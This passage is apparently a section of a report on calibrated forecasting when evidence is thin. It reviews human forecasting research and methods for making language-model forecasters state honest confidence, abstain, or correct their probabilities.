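Without such habits, people often misjudge how much their evidence supports. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence (how striking it is) from its weight (how much of it there is, similar to Keynes's use of the term). They told students that a coin landed on one side 60% of the time, without saying which side, then showed them various results and asked how confident they were that the coin favored heads.

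Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds are therefore

1.5^(heads − tails).

Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. That difference is three for both three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen, so both justify 77% confidence. The students' median answer was about 85% for three out of three and about 60% for ten out of seventeen. They paid more attention to the proportion of heads than to the number of spins, so they were overconfident when the sample was small and lopsided and underconfident when it was large and nearly even.

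A forecaster who finds one dramatic article about the minister faces the same temptation as the students who saw three heads in a row. The language models in the coin-toss experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues made less consistent mistakes. They gave old tosses too much or too little weight, depending on how the text presented them.

### When "50" means "don't know"

People may also answer "50%" when they have no idea. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin examined the unusually large number of 50s in surveys that ask for probabilities. They argued that many respondents say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know, not that the event will happen half the time. Later, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that people gave fewer 50s when they marked their answer on a visible scale from 0 to 100 than when they could write any number.

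Forecasters who say 50% because they have no idea distort group averages. If two thirds of a group correctly say 15% about the finance minister and the rest say 50% for this reason, the average is 27%. An analyst could easily take that to mean the group knows something about the minister.

Experienced decision makers also sometimes say 50% when they are unsure. Tetlock and Gardner recount that President Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from about 30% to 95%, and that Obama called it a coin flip. The average of the advisers' estimates would have been well above 50%. Obama may have been expressing how uncertain he felt, or how little he thought the estimates should affect the decision. A machine's forecast of 50% is ambiguous in the same way.

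### Ranges that are too narrow

People are usually more overconfident when they give ranges than when they give probabilities. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market's return from finance executives. Only 36% of the executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return. If the errors were normally distributed, the ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the returns.

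When the market was volatile, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and their ranges missed most often in those periods. So they noticed the added uncertainty but underestimated it, as the language models did on the questions where they searched repeatedly. The 36% is less precise than it would be with 13,300 independent forecasts, because all the executives were forecasting the same market over about ten years, and one crash made thousands of their ranges miss at once.

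*The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) proposes that people accurately describe the cases they remember but assume that those cases are typical of all cases. A small sample usually shows less variation than the full set of cases, so ranges based on it are too narrow. The forecaster with four past values makes a similar mistake.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge describe a partial remedy in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010). They divided all possible answers into intervals and had people assign a probability to each. People were much less overconfident when their ranges were built from these probabilities than when they gave ranges directly. The method gave them no new information, so they had probably been ignoring possibilities they could have considered.

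Some people seem better than others at recognizing when they know too little. *Predicting progress* describes a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. Those with more intellectual humility, or awareness of the limits of their knowledge, updated their forecasts more often and gave better calibrated ranges. Their advantage was clearest in volatile subjects. The study didn't assign humility at random, so something else about these people might explain the result. Seeing other people's varied predictions did not improve accuracy.

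### Choosing which questions to answer

Tournament forecasters could skip questions, and a person who knows little about a subject has a good reason to. This complicates comparisons of skill.

| | Score on easy questions | Score on hard questions | Questions answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.04 | 0.18 | 20 easy, 80 hard | 0.152 |
| Forecaster B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 80 easy, 20 hard | 0.080 |

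In this invented example, A is better on both kinds of question, but B's average looks almost twice as good. Comparing forecasters only on questions they both answered could avoid this, but it discards data and ignores what their choice of questions might reveal.

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, tested whether forecasters' choices of which questions to answer indicate their skill. They started with a statistical model that estimates each person's ability from their forecasts, much as exam designers estimate ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. They then added each person's choice of questions to the model. Better forecasters tended to answer more questions, so including the choices improved the estimates of ability.

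Skipping many questions was therefore, if anything, a sign of lower skill. That doesn't make skipping unwise, because people may answer more questions when they are more motivated, and motivated people also do more research. Skilled forecasters also have less need to skip, since they can use a base rate when they have no special knowledge. To learn whether people skip the right questions, researchers would have to ask them to forecast the skipped ones too and see whether those forecasts were worse.

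### Why one person should be more cautious than a group

In the earlier example of an event with a 50% chance, one fairly reliable report justified a forecast of 65%, and three independent reports that agreed justified 86%. If three people each read only one of those reports, each should forecast 65%, so their average is also 65%.

None of the three made a mistake. Each was right to stay fairly close to 50% given how little they knew, but the average doesn't reflect that the group knows more than any member. Baron, Mellers and colleagues give this as one of the explanations in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). The usual correction, called extremizing, raises the odds of the average to some power:

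p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 3, 65% becomes 86%. With a = 1, nothing changes, which is correct if all three people read the same report.

The paper's other explanation is random error. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, but one person's odds are four times too high and another's are four times too low. Their forecasts are 98.7% and 82.6%, which average to 91%. The low forecast pulls the average down more than the high one raises it, because there is little room above 95%. Taking the median of many forecasts avoids this problem but doesn't correct for people holding different information.

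Extremizing can produce large errors when evidence is thin and the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose three people know that 15% of finance ministers leave in a quarter, and each has heard a different rumor that doubles the odds. Each forecasts 26%. Combining the rumors would give odds of 0.18 × 2 × 2 × 2, or about 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 59%. The formula with a = 3 instead pushes the average away from 50%, to 4%. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, warn that extremizing can worsen calibration when forecasters share a biased prior. Their method first estimates that prior.

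When a machine forecaster combines several runs, it matters most whether the runs found different evidence. If they all used the same five articles, their agreement doesn't justify more confidence than any single run does.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used data from the Good Judgment Project to study why some forecasters are better than others. Its model divides performance into bias, information and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is variation unrelated to them.

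They illustrate the idea with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice while forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. The base rate, m, is 25%. Measuring each part directly in probabilities, which is simpler than the scale the full model uses, gives

expected Brier score = m(1 − m) − information + noise + bias².

| What the forecaster sees | Forecasts | Information | Noise | Expected Brier score |
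|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.063 | 0 | 0.125 |
| An unrelated toss, mistaken for the first | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 |
| One real toss and one unrelated toss, mistaken for the pair | 0% or 100% | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

The forecaster in the last row has as much real information as the one who saw the first toss, but does worse than one who saw nothing. Thin evidence creates this danger because a forecaster with few relevant reports may start reacting to irrelevant ones. Aggarwal's price panels tested language models for the same mistake.

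Satopää and colleagues compared the tournament forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, counting "yes" as a change from the status quo. Training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. Good Judgment's *Want better forecasting?* reports that superforecasters also had less bias and better information. A common rule of thumb from this research is that about half of the improvement comes from lower noise, a quarter from lower bias and a quarter from better information.

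Ordinary volunteers overestimated the likelihood of change, and training meant to reduce this bias hardly did so. On the model's scale, where zero means no bias and positive values mean overestimating change, untrained individuals scored 0.46 and trained individuals 0.45. Trained teams scored 0.22, and superforecasters were close to unbiased at −0.09.

Satopää and colleagues also ran a simulation with a base rate of 21% and values chosen to resemble untrained individuals. Those values imply an average forecast of 41%. Without the bias, the average would be 28%, still above the base rate, because noise pushes the average toward 50% when most events are unlikely.

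The comparison doesn't isolate what superforecasters do differently. The project chose them for their accuracy, and they worked in teams with other strong forecasters. In the model, noise is any variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, so it can come from careless reading, poor memory or translating a vague feeling into a number. The main analysis also didn't separate questions with plenty of evidence from questions with little.

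The time left before the deadline is a rough proxy for how much information forecasters have. Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days. According to the summary in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, teams had much less noise than individuals throughout, better information close to the deadline, and less bias further from it. So when information was scarcer, the teams' advantage came more from how they used it than from having more of it.

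Machine forecasters already use one of these remedies when they combine several runs. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging improves human forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. Averaging many runs of one model should likewise make its forecasts steadier, but it won't correct a bias that the runs share or supply a missing article.

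### Stating confidence separately from likelihood

US intelligence analysts have to describe likelihood and confidence separately. The directive that sets their standards, ICD 203 (2015), links seven terms to ranges of probability, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Analysts also explain how confident they are in the basis for the judgment, which can depend on the quantity and quality of their sources and how well they understand the subject. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

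An analyst with no recent reports could write that the finance minister is "very unlikely" (the directive's term for a 5% to 20% chance) to leave this quarter. The analyst would then state in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the forecast rests only on how often such ministers leave. Another analyst who had spoken to the prime minister's staff might give the same likelihood with high confidence.

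The separation helps only if readers understand it, and "confidence" can mean several things. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser distinguish the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the judgment might change with new information. In one of their experiments, each affected how national security professionals evaluated a high-stakes decision. In another, inexperienced forecasters could tell the three apart when making political forecasts.

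These results are encouraging, but the experiments included explanations of what each kind of confidence meant. A reader who sees only "low confidence" has to guess whether the sources are unreliable, the experts disagree or an important report is due tomorrow. The last possibility matters most to someone deciding whether to wait.

Even the likelihood terms are easy to misread. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu and colleagues tested how readers in 24 countries interpreted the similar terms used by the UN's climate panel. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they misread them less when the numerical range was printed alongside. A machine forecaster could easily add the range, and could replace "low confidence" with the reason for it, such as a search that found nothing.

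### Where crowds are biased

*The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of a paper in *PNAS*, is the largest recent study of human forecasts. It covers 1,014,122 forecasts from ten years of questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. It found that events happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, and that this calibration "emerges early, when information is scarce and uncertainty remains high".

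NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), citing the published paper, reports that the crowds were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Their accuracy improved later mainly because they got better at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. A good forecaster's probabilities should spread out from the base rate in this way as evidence arrives.

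But the crowds were biased on some important subjects. They overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of events related to elections, so no single correction would work for every subject. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project also overestimated change, so the bias on conflict and technology may have a similar cause.

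Opposite biases like these can cancel out in the overall figures. The published abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), reports good calibration overall and then mentions these biases. A million forecasts also contain fewer than a million independent tests, since a single war can decide many contracts.

Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is a poor standard. In sports without draws, half of all teams win, so a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated and completely uninformative. Decker uses Brier scores and finds that prediction markets consistently beat every other forecast tested except sports betting markets. The objection is a sound criticism of using calibration to measure skill. It matters less when evidence is thin, because a crowd that knows nothing about the individual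 teams should give each one a 50% chance.

Trading volume in a prediction market isn't a reliable sign of how much evidence is behind the forecast either. Decker found no general tendency for markets with more money in them to be more accurate, though people may bet most on questions that are hard to forecast.

A machine forecaster that stays close to the market price when it finds no news will usually do well, but it will also copy the crowd's tendency to overestimate the likelihood of war and technological change.

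### What a fair comparison would require

People and machines should forecast the same questions on the same day, and neither group should see the other's forecasts or a market price. The people should also be able to work in teams and update their forecasts as they normally do.

Researchers should classify each question as evidence-rich or evidence-poor before anyone knows the outcome. This takes more than counting articles, because a question that is evidence-poor for a person can be evidence-rich for a machine. De Neufville describes how Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board, which few human forecasters could have done in time. But such systems can't always open web pages that a person can read.

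If human and machine forecasters do their own research, comparing them measures how well they find and judge evidence, which is what a user cares about. Giving them all the same set of articles measures judgment alone. Researchers could also give some forecasters the full set and others only one or two articles, then check whether confidence falls as much as accuracy for humans and for machines.

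The comparison would need many questions. FutureEval is the closest existing competition, but in spring 2026 only 99 of the bots' questions, about a third, also went to the professionals, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. If half of those 99 had little evidence and a forecaster was right on 65% of that half, the standard error of that accuracy would be about 7 percentage points. A gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy could then easily be chance. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take more than 350 such questions with little evidence.

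No published comparison seems to meet all these conditions. ForecastBench's superforecasters answered different questions from the current machines. Halawi and colleagues compared their system with human crowds at different numbers of articles, but reported only Brier scores for those groups, and the people could read whatever they liked. In a survey that Good Judgment describes, many forecasters thought AI struggles with geopolitical questions when data are sparse. One superforecaster listed "knowing when not to be confident" among the hardest skills for machines to acquire. No existing competition has tested these informed opinions.

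## Why models answer anyway, and what training and system design change

Students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers should guess whenever they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the same incentive applies to language models, because most of the tests developers use to compare them give zero points both for an error and for "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

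The researchers checked ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades each reply from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may score lower than a reply of fair quality that contains made-up information. Models can guess even when a prompt tells them not to. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

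Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty for an error would be t/(1 − t) points. This is the abstention rule given earlier, solved for the penalty. For t = 75% the penalty is 3 points, although the paper's example gives 2. Stating the threshold would also remove the ambiguity in AA-Omniscience's instruction to answer only if "confident".

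Their argument proves that guessing is the best policy under this kind of grading, but not that the grading causes much of the overconfidence in real models. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report an early test of whether it does. They trained copies of three models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, under two rewards. One gave a point for a right answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. The other subtracted points for errors. They then scored all the copies with a penalty for errors, on a scale where a perfect score was 0.30 and always abstaining scored zero.

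Copies trained without the penalty did worse in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45. On trivia questions, for example, the largest model scored −0.13 after training without the penalty and +0.03 after training with it. Models should be expected to do better on the scoring rule they trained on, but the size of the difference shows how strongly a reward that doesn't penalize errors can encourage guessing.

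Forecasting benchmarks usually use Brier scores or similar measures, which penalize false confidence, so the incentive to guess comes mostly from a model's other training. A habit of giving definite answers could carry over to forecasts, but these experiments did not test that.

### How right-or-wrong rewards can harm calibration

Pretraining a language model to predict text tends to make its probabilities well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues explain that if the model's high probabilities were too high in general, lowering them all by a common factor would improve its predictions, so training would tend to make that change. They reprint results from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

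Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its answers earn more reward. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance, and a model chooses between them in those proportions. It will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always chooses A, it will be right 60% of the time. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right therefore pushes the model's probability of choosing A toward 100%, and that probability no longer matches A's 60% chance of being right.

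Training can also make the probabilities a model states in words unreliable. If the reward depends only on the answer, "60% sure" and "99% sure" are rewarded equally, so training does nothing to keep the number accurate. Training on human ratings may push it upward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists rewarding confident replies, whether or not they are correct, as one cause of overconfidence.

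However, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a leading forecasting system, reports that language models hedge, for example by giving 60% to an event that deserves 85%. The system's developers suspect that the same kind of training, on human feedback, causes this. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, found that the models they tested were overconfident. Both findings could be right if models are too cautious when evidence is good and too confident when it is thin.

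### Inputs far from the training data

An older theoretical result concerns networks that classify images and similar data. In 2019, Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved that many common networks become more confident as an input moves away from their training data. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces. Far enough out in any direction, the network stays on one piece, so the gap g between the scores of two classes usually grows at a constant rate. With two classes, the network's confidence is

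1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 10 gives more than 99.99%. A Gaussian process, by contrast, returns to its long-run mean when it has no data nearby.

The proof doesn't apply directly to language models. It concerns inputs whose numbers grow without limit, such as an image with impossibly bright pixels. Language models read words from a fixed vocabulary, and most rescale their internal numbers at every layer. A question about an obscure finance minister is unusual in meaning but contains no extreme numbers. The result is still relevant in a weaker sense, because nothing in a language model's design makes its forecast return to the base rate on unfamiliar questions. The model has to learn to do that in training.

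### Rewards for accurate confidence

One remedy is to reward the model for its stated confidence as well as its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) takes this approach, as does OpenForecaster, a forecasting model that Chandak and colleagues released in 2025. A simple version of the reward gives 1 point for a right answer and then subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the expected reward is

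p² − (c − p)².

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The model earns the most by stating 60%. The point for a right answer is also necessary, because otherwise a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. When right answers earn a point, that absurd answer still earns nothing, while an honest attempt earns 0.36 on average.

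This reward also favors recognizing thin evidence. The system in the earlier example that said 80% on every question would earn a higher reward if it distinguished questions with plenty of evidence from those with little. But a model can learn the difference only if its training includes enough questions with thin evidence, and it gets no such practice if every training question comes with five good articles.

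Dai and colleagues tested OpenForecaster and a second model, Future-as-a-label, which was trained with a logarithmic score that also rewards honest probabilities. The main test had 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and a separate one had 3,208 from Kalshi. The table lists each trained model after the general-purpose model it was trained from.

| Model | Brier score, main test | ECE, main test | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
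|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |

Training roughly halved the calibration error on the main test. On Kalshi, OpenForecaster kept a smaller advantage, while Future-as-a-label did worse than the model it came from. A reward for honest probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on a new set of questions. The models seem to have forecast from the text of each question alone, so most of these forecasts probably rested on little recent information. But the study gives only averages and doesn't compare questions that had more evidence with questions that had less.

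### Training a model to abstain, or checking its answers

Terven and colleagues compared two ways to make Qwen3-14B abstain when it should. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to choose between answering and writing "IDK". Each question came with a confidence threshold τ. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong answer scored −τ, and abstaining scored zero, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeded τ.

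In the second method, the researchers left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector, another adapted copy of Qwen3-14B, to judge its answers. They trained the selector on 8,000 examples of questions with proposed answers, which they had labeled right or wrong. At test time, the selector estimated the chance that an answer was right, and the system showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. The researchers also tried a filter that needed fewer resources, in which they asked the original model whether its answer was true and rescaled the result.

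The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and NQ-Open contains questions people typed into Google.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: answers wrong | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: answers wrong | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
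| Best version with reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model with filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | n/a | 0 | 0% | n/a | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the system answered more questions and made fewer errors with the selector than with the filter. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released only two of 2,000. Most of the gain in score came at the 65% threshold, where the two methods answered about equally often but 16% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23% of the filter's. The four versions of reinforcement learning differed in details such as how many responses the training compared at once, but these details had no consistent effect across three training runs.

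Terven and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning can fail to teach the model to abstain. Training compares eight responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight are answers, the penalty for answering lowers every reward equally and doesn't change which responses are reinforced. The model then learns which answers are better, but gets no signal that it should have abstained. The comparison with the selector is also uneven, because the selector trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning used 504.

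On NQ-Open, every method did worse than always abstaining. The researchers had trained the selector and set its probability scale on TriviaQA, and the scale was wrong for the new questions. At the 65% threshold, the system breaks even when 35% of its answers are wrong, but 46% were wrong. Automatic grading had rejected some correct answers, and when the researchers corrected the grading errors they found in the answers they reviewed, the selector's score rose to −0.004.

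The study used factual questions with no documents and did not group them by how much evidence was available. A selector for forecasts would probably need to read the retrieved articles too, since they can determine whether a forecast is sound or a guess. Training a forecasting model to decline also risks making it decline events that are partly predictable. Aggarwal's small model learned to decline these along with coin flips.

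### Correcting forecasts afterward

Developers can also adjust a forecaster's numbers without changing the forecaster itself. Platt scaling, a common method, multiplies the logarithm of a forecast's odds by one constant and adds another. AIA Forecaster multiplies by √3 and adds nothing, so its correction matches the extremizing formula used for human crowds. It changes 60% to 67%, 80% to 92% and 15% to 5%.

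This correction improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108 on 498 ForecastBench questions, but it does not help every forecaster. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that Platt scaling worsened the score of a GPT-5.1 system by 1.7%. Dai and colleagues fitted a correction for Qwen3-32B using Metaculus and Polymarket questions. It lowered the calibration error from 0.111 to 0.079 on later questions from those platforms, but raised it from 0.097 to 0.148 on Kalshi questions.

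AIA Forecaster's correction, like extremizing the average of a human crowd, can make forecasts worse when there is little evidence. If a forecaster finds no news about the finance minister and gives the base rate of 15%, the correction turns this into 5% and worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.011. The correction is meant to undo hedging, but here 15% was already the right answer.

A correction formula that uses only the forecast can't fix a fault limited to evidence-poor questions, because it adjusts equal forecasts by the same amount. For example, a system might forecast 80% on every question and be right 95% of the time with good evidence and 65% of the time without it. If developers fit the formula on a set of questions where 90% have good evidence, the system will be right on 92% of the set, so the formula will raise every forecast to 92%. Forecasts on the evidence-poor questions,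 which were 15 points too high, will then be 27 points too high.

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, the small model that Dai and colleagues trained to correct other models' forecasts, is more flexible because it takes the question as input as well as the forecast. It describes the possible probabilities with beta distributions. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both average 60%, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 percentage points. The calibrator's score on an outcome depends only on the average, so training it to choose the right width also requires the spread of human forecasts.

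On Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, the calibrator lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and the calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027. It also lowered Qwen3-32B's calibration error on Kalshi to 0.059, where Platt scaling had raised it. The calibrator could learn that questions about obscure countries call for more caution. But it gives the same result for a 30% forecast about the finance minister whether the forecaster read forty articles or found none.

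The calibrator may also have learned little about thin evidence from its training data. Dai and colleagues removed questions with little trading or few forecasts, which probably had the least coverage. For Polymarket questions, the calibrator learned its widths from how much the price moved over time, but a price can stay still because the outcome is obvious or because nobody has any news. The study doesn't break down its results by amount of evidence.

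Unlike the other corrections, conformal prediction guarantees that a 90% range contains the true value at least 90% of the time on average, if the new case comes from the same process as the old ones. The method sorts n past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the distance on each side of the new forecast. With 99 past errors, this is the 90th smallest. With nine, it is the largest, and with fewer than nine, the method cannot give a finite range.

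Average coverage can hide ranges that are too narrow on questions with little evidence. If a model's ranges contain the true value 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 70% of the time on the rest, overall coverage is 90%. Developers can calculate separate ranges for evidence-rich and evidence-poor questions, but they then need a record of errors for each group.

Conformal methods for abstention have another drawback, which Terven and colleagues mention but did not test. These methods limit the share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer, on which it releases a wrong answer. If a system answers ten questions out of 100 and gets five wrong, that share is only 5%, although half of its answers were wrong.

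### Searching until disagreements are resolved

AIA Forecaster, from Bridgewater AIA Labs, is designed to improve the evidence before adjusting any probability. Several language-model agents, ten in most tests, research the question separately, each choosing new searches based on its earlier results. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements in their reasoning, such as different base rates, and runs new searches to settle them. If the supervisor has high confidence in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise it uses the average of the agents' forecasts.

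Letting the agents choose their own searches improved the Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.123 without search to 0.114. Three searches planned in advance, using the same search provider, gave 0.117. The supervisor scored 0.1125, slightly better than the roughly 0.114 from a simple average. A supervisor that could not search scored 0.117, worse than the average, because it overweighted unusual forecasts.

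The supervisor searches when the agents disagree, but disagreement is only a partial sign of thin evidence. If all ten agents find nothing about the finance minister and forecast 15%, the supervisor has no conflict to investigate. The same would happen if all ten relied on one copied rumor. A developer could add a rule that starts another search whenever the agents have found fewer than, say, three independent reports.

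Alur and colleagues tested a forecasting system on live prediction-market questions, with and without search, and blocked its access to market prices both times. On the 64 markets that closed within days, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Without search, it did worse than forecasting 50% on every question, which would have scored 0.25.

The score of 0.361 doesn't fit the claim that models always hedge. If every forecast had been between 40% and 60%, the score could not have been worse than 0.36, even if all of them were on the wrong side of 50%. Many forecasts must have been far from 50% and wrong. If the researchers left the final correction on, it would have made these forecasts more extreme, but it can't have moved them to the wrong side. The system seems to have been too cautious with good evidence and too confident without it, and a single correction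 handles that combination worst.

Sixty-four markets are a small sample, and markets that close within days may not be typical. On 1,750 markets that were still open, the system's forecasts typically differed from the market price by 30 percentage points without search and 23 with it. The effect of search was much smaller here, but this comparison measures only agreement with the market, because the outcomes were still unknown. The report gives no calibration results with or without search, and its main results are averages over all questions.

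Yuan, Alur and colleagues later trained a supervisor to compare forecasts on related questions. For each question, another model wrote variants whose probabilities constrain one another. For example, the chance that the finance minister leaves by March can't exceed the chance that he leaves by June. The supervisor used the forecasts and the reasoning behind them to revise the forecasts together. This improved the average Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs on the original question. Without the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. The study doesn't show whether the method's benefit changes when little evidence is available, and forecasts can be consistent with one another even if they are all based on the same guess.

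### Starting from a base rate and weighing each report alone

*LEAP* builds the base rate into the calculation. The system first sets a prior, its forecast before it uses any evidence. It calculates the prior from numerical history if a reliable record exists, and otherwise a language model estimates it from background knowledge. The model then reads each piece of evidence separately and labels how strongly it supports or opposes each outcome. Fixed rules turn the labels into likelihood ratios, and a formula combines them with the prior. The system keeps only one report from each source, so copied articles don't count several times.

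If no evidence turns up, the forecast equals the prior. A language model that reads everything at once has no such safeguard. Because the system's last step is a formula, anyone can also remove one report and recalculate the forecast without running the model again.

The forecast's quality then depends on the prior and the labels. When several options can be true, a label of strong support starts with a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. One report with that label would move a 15% forecast to 50%, and two from different sources would move it to 85%, before any adjustment for reliability. If the model labels a stray rumor as strong support, the forecast will move much too far. If the model knows no reliable base rate, the system uses an "unbiased and conservative" prior. If that means equal chances for every option, a yes-or-no question about the minister would start at 50% instead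 of 15%.

The researchers tested the parts of the system on 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and gave every version the same evidence.

| Version | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads all the evidence at once | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same, with LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| LEAP without its prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping reports by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

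Removing the prior made LEAP worse than the ordinary method. Giving the ordinary method the same prior helped only a little, so both the prior and the separate treatment of evidence seem to matter. The full benchmark also included many research and browsing tasks that the researchers had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. These differ from forecasts because their answers already exist.

LEAP's advantage in limiting overconfidence grew from 13 to 23 percentage points as the time between collecting evidence and learning the outcome rose from 7 to 60 days. The researchers take this as a sign that the system becomes more cautious when evidence is weaker. That is plausible, but the time until the outcome is an imperfect measure of how much evidence is available. Splitting 60 tasks by time also leaves few in each group. The researchers did not sort the tasks by amount of evidence or remove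 evidence to see whether confidence fell with accuracy.

### Separating absent from conflicting evidence

A forecast near 50% can mean that a model has no evidence or that its evidence conflicts. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes scientific hypotheses, tests them on data and looks for results that change a model's beliefs. To measure a belief, the system repeatedly asks a language model whether a hypothesis is true, for example 30 times with GPT-4o. If k of n replies are "true", the system represents the belief as Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). It then shows the model the experimental results, asks again, and adds the new counts to the old ones.

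The researchers explain in a February 2026 update why they combine the counts themselves. GPT-4o first gave a 96% probability that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After the researchers showed it 25 facts in favor and 25 against, its probability fell to 51%. If the facts on each side were equally strong, they should have canceled out and left the probability at 96%. The model had dropped its prior and reported only the balance of the new evidence. A forecaster that does this with two contradictory rumors about the finance minister would move from 15% to about 50%.

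Adding the counts keeps some of the prior but doesn't solve the problem. If all 30 replies were "true" before the model saw the facts and 15 of 30 were afterward, the combined belief would be 74%. The width of the distribution is also misleading, because it depends on how often the researchers ask. With 300 replies at each stage and the same proportions, the standard deviation would fall from 5.5 percentage points to 1.8 without any new information about health.

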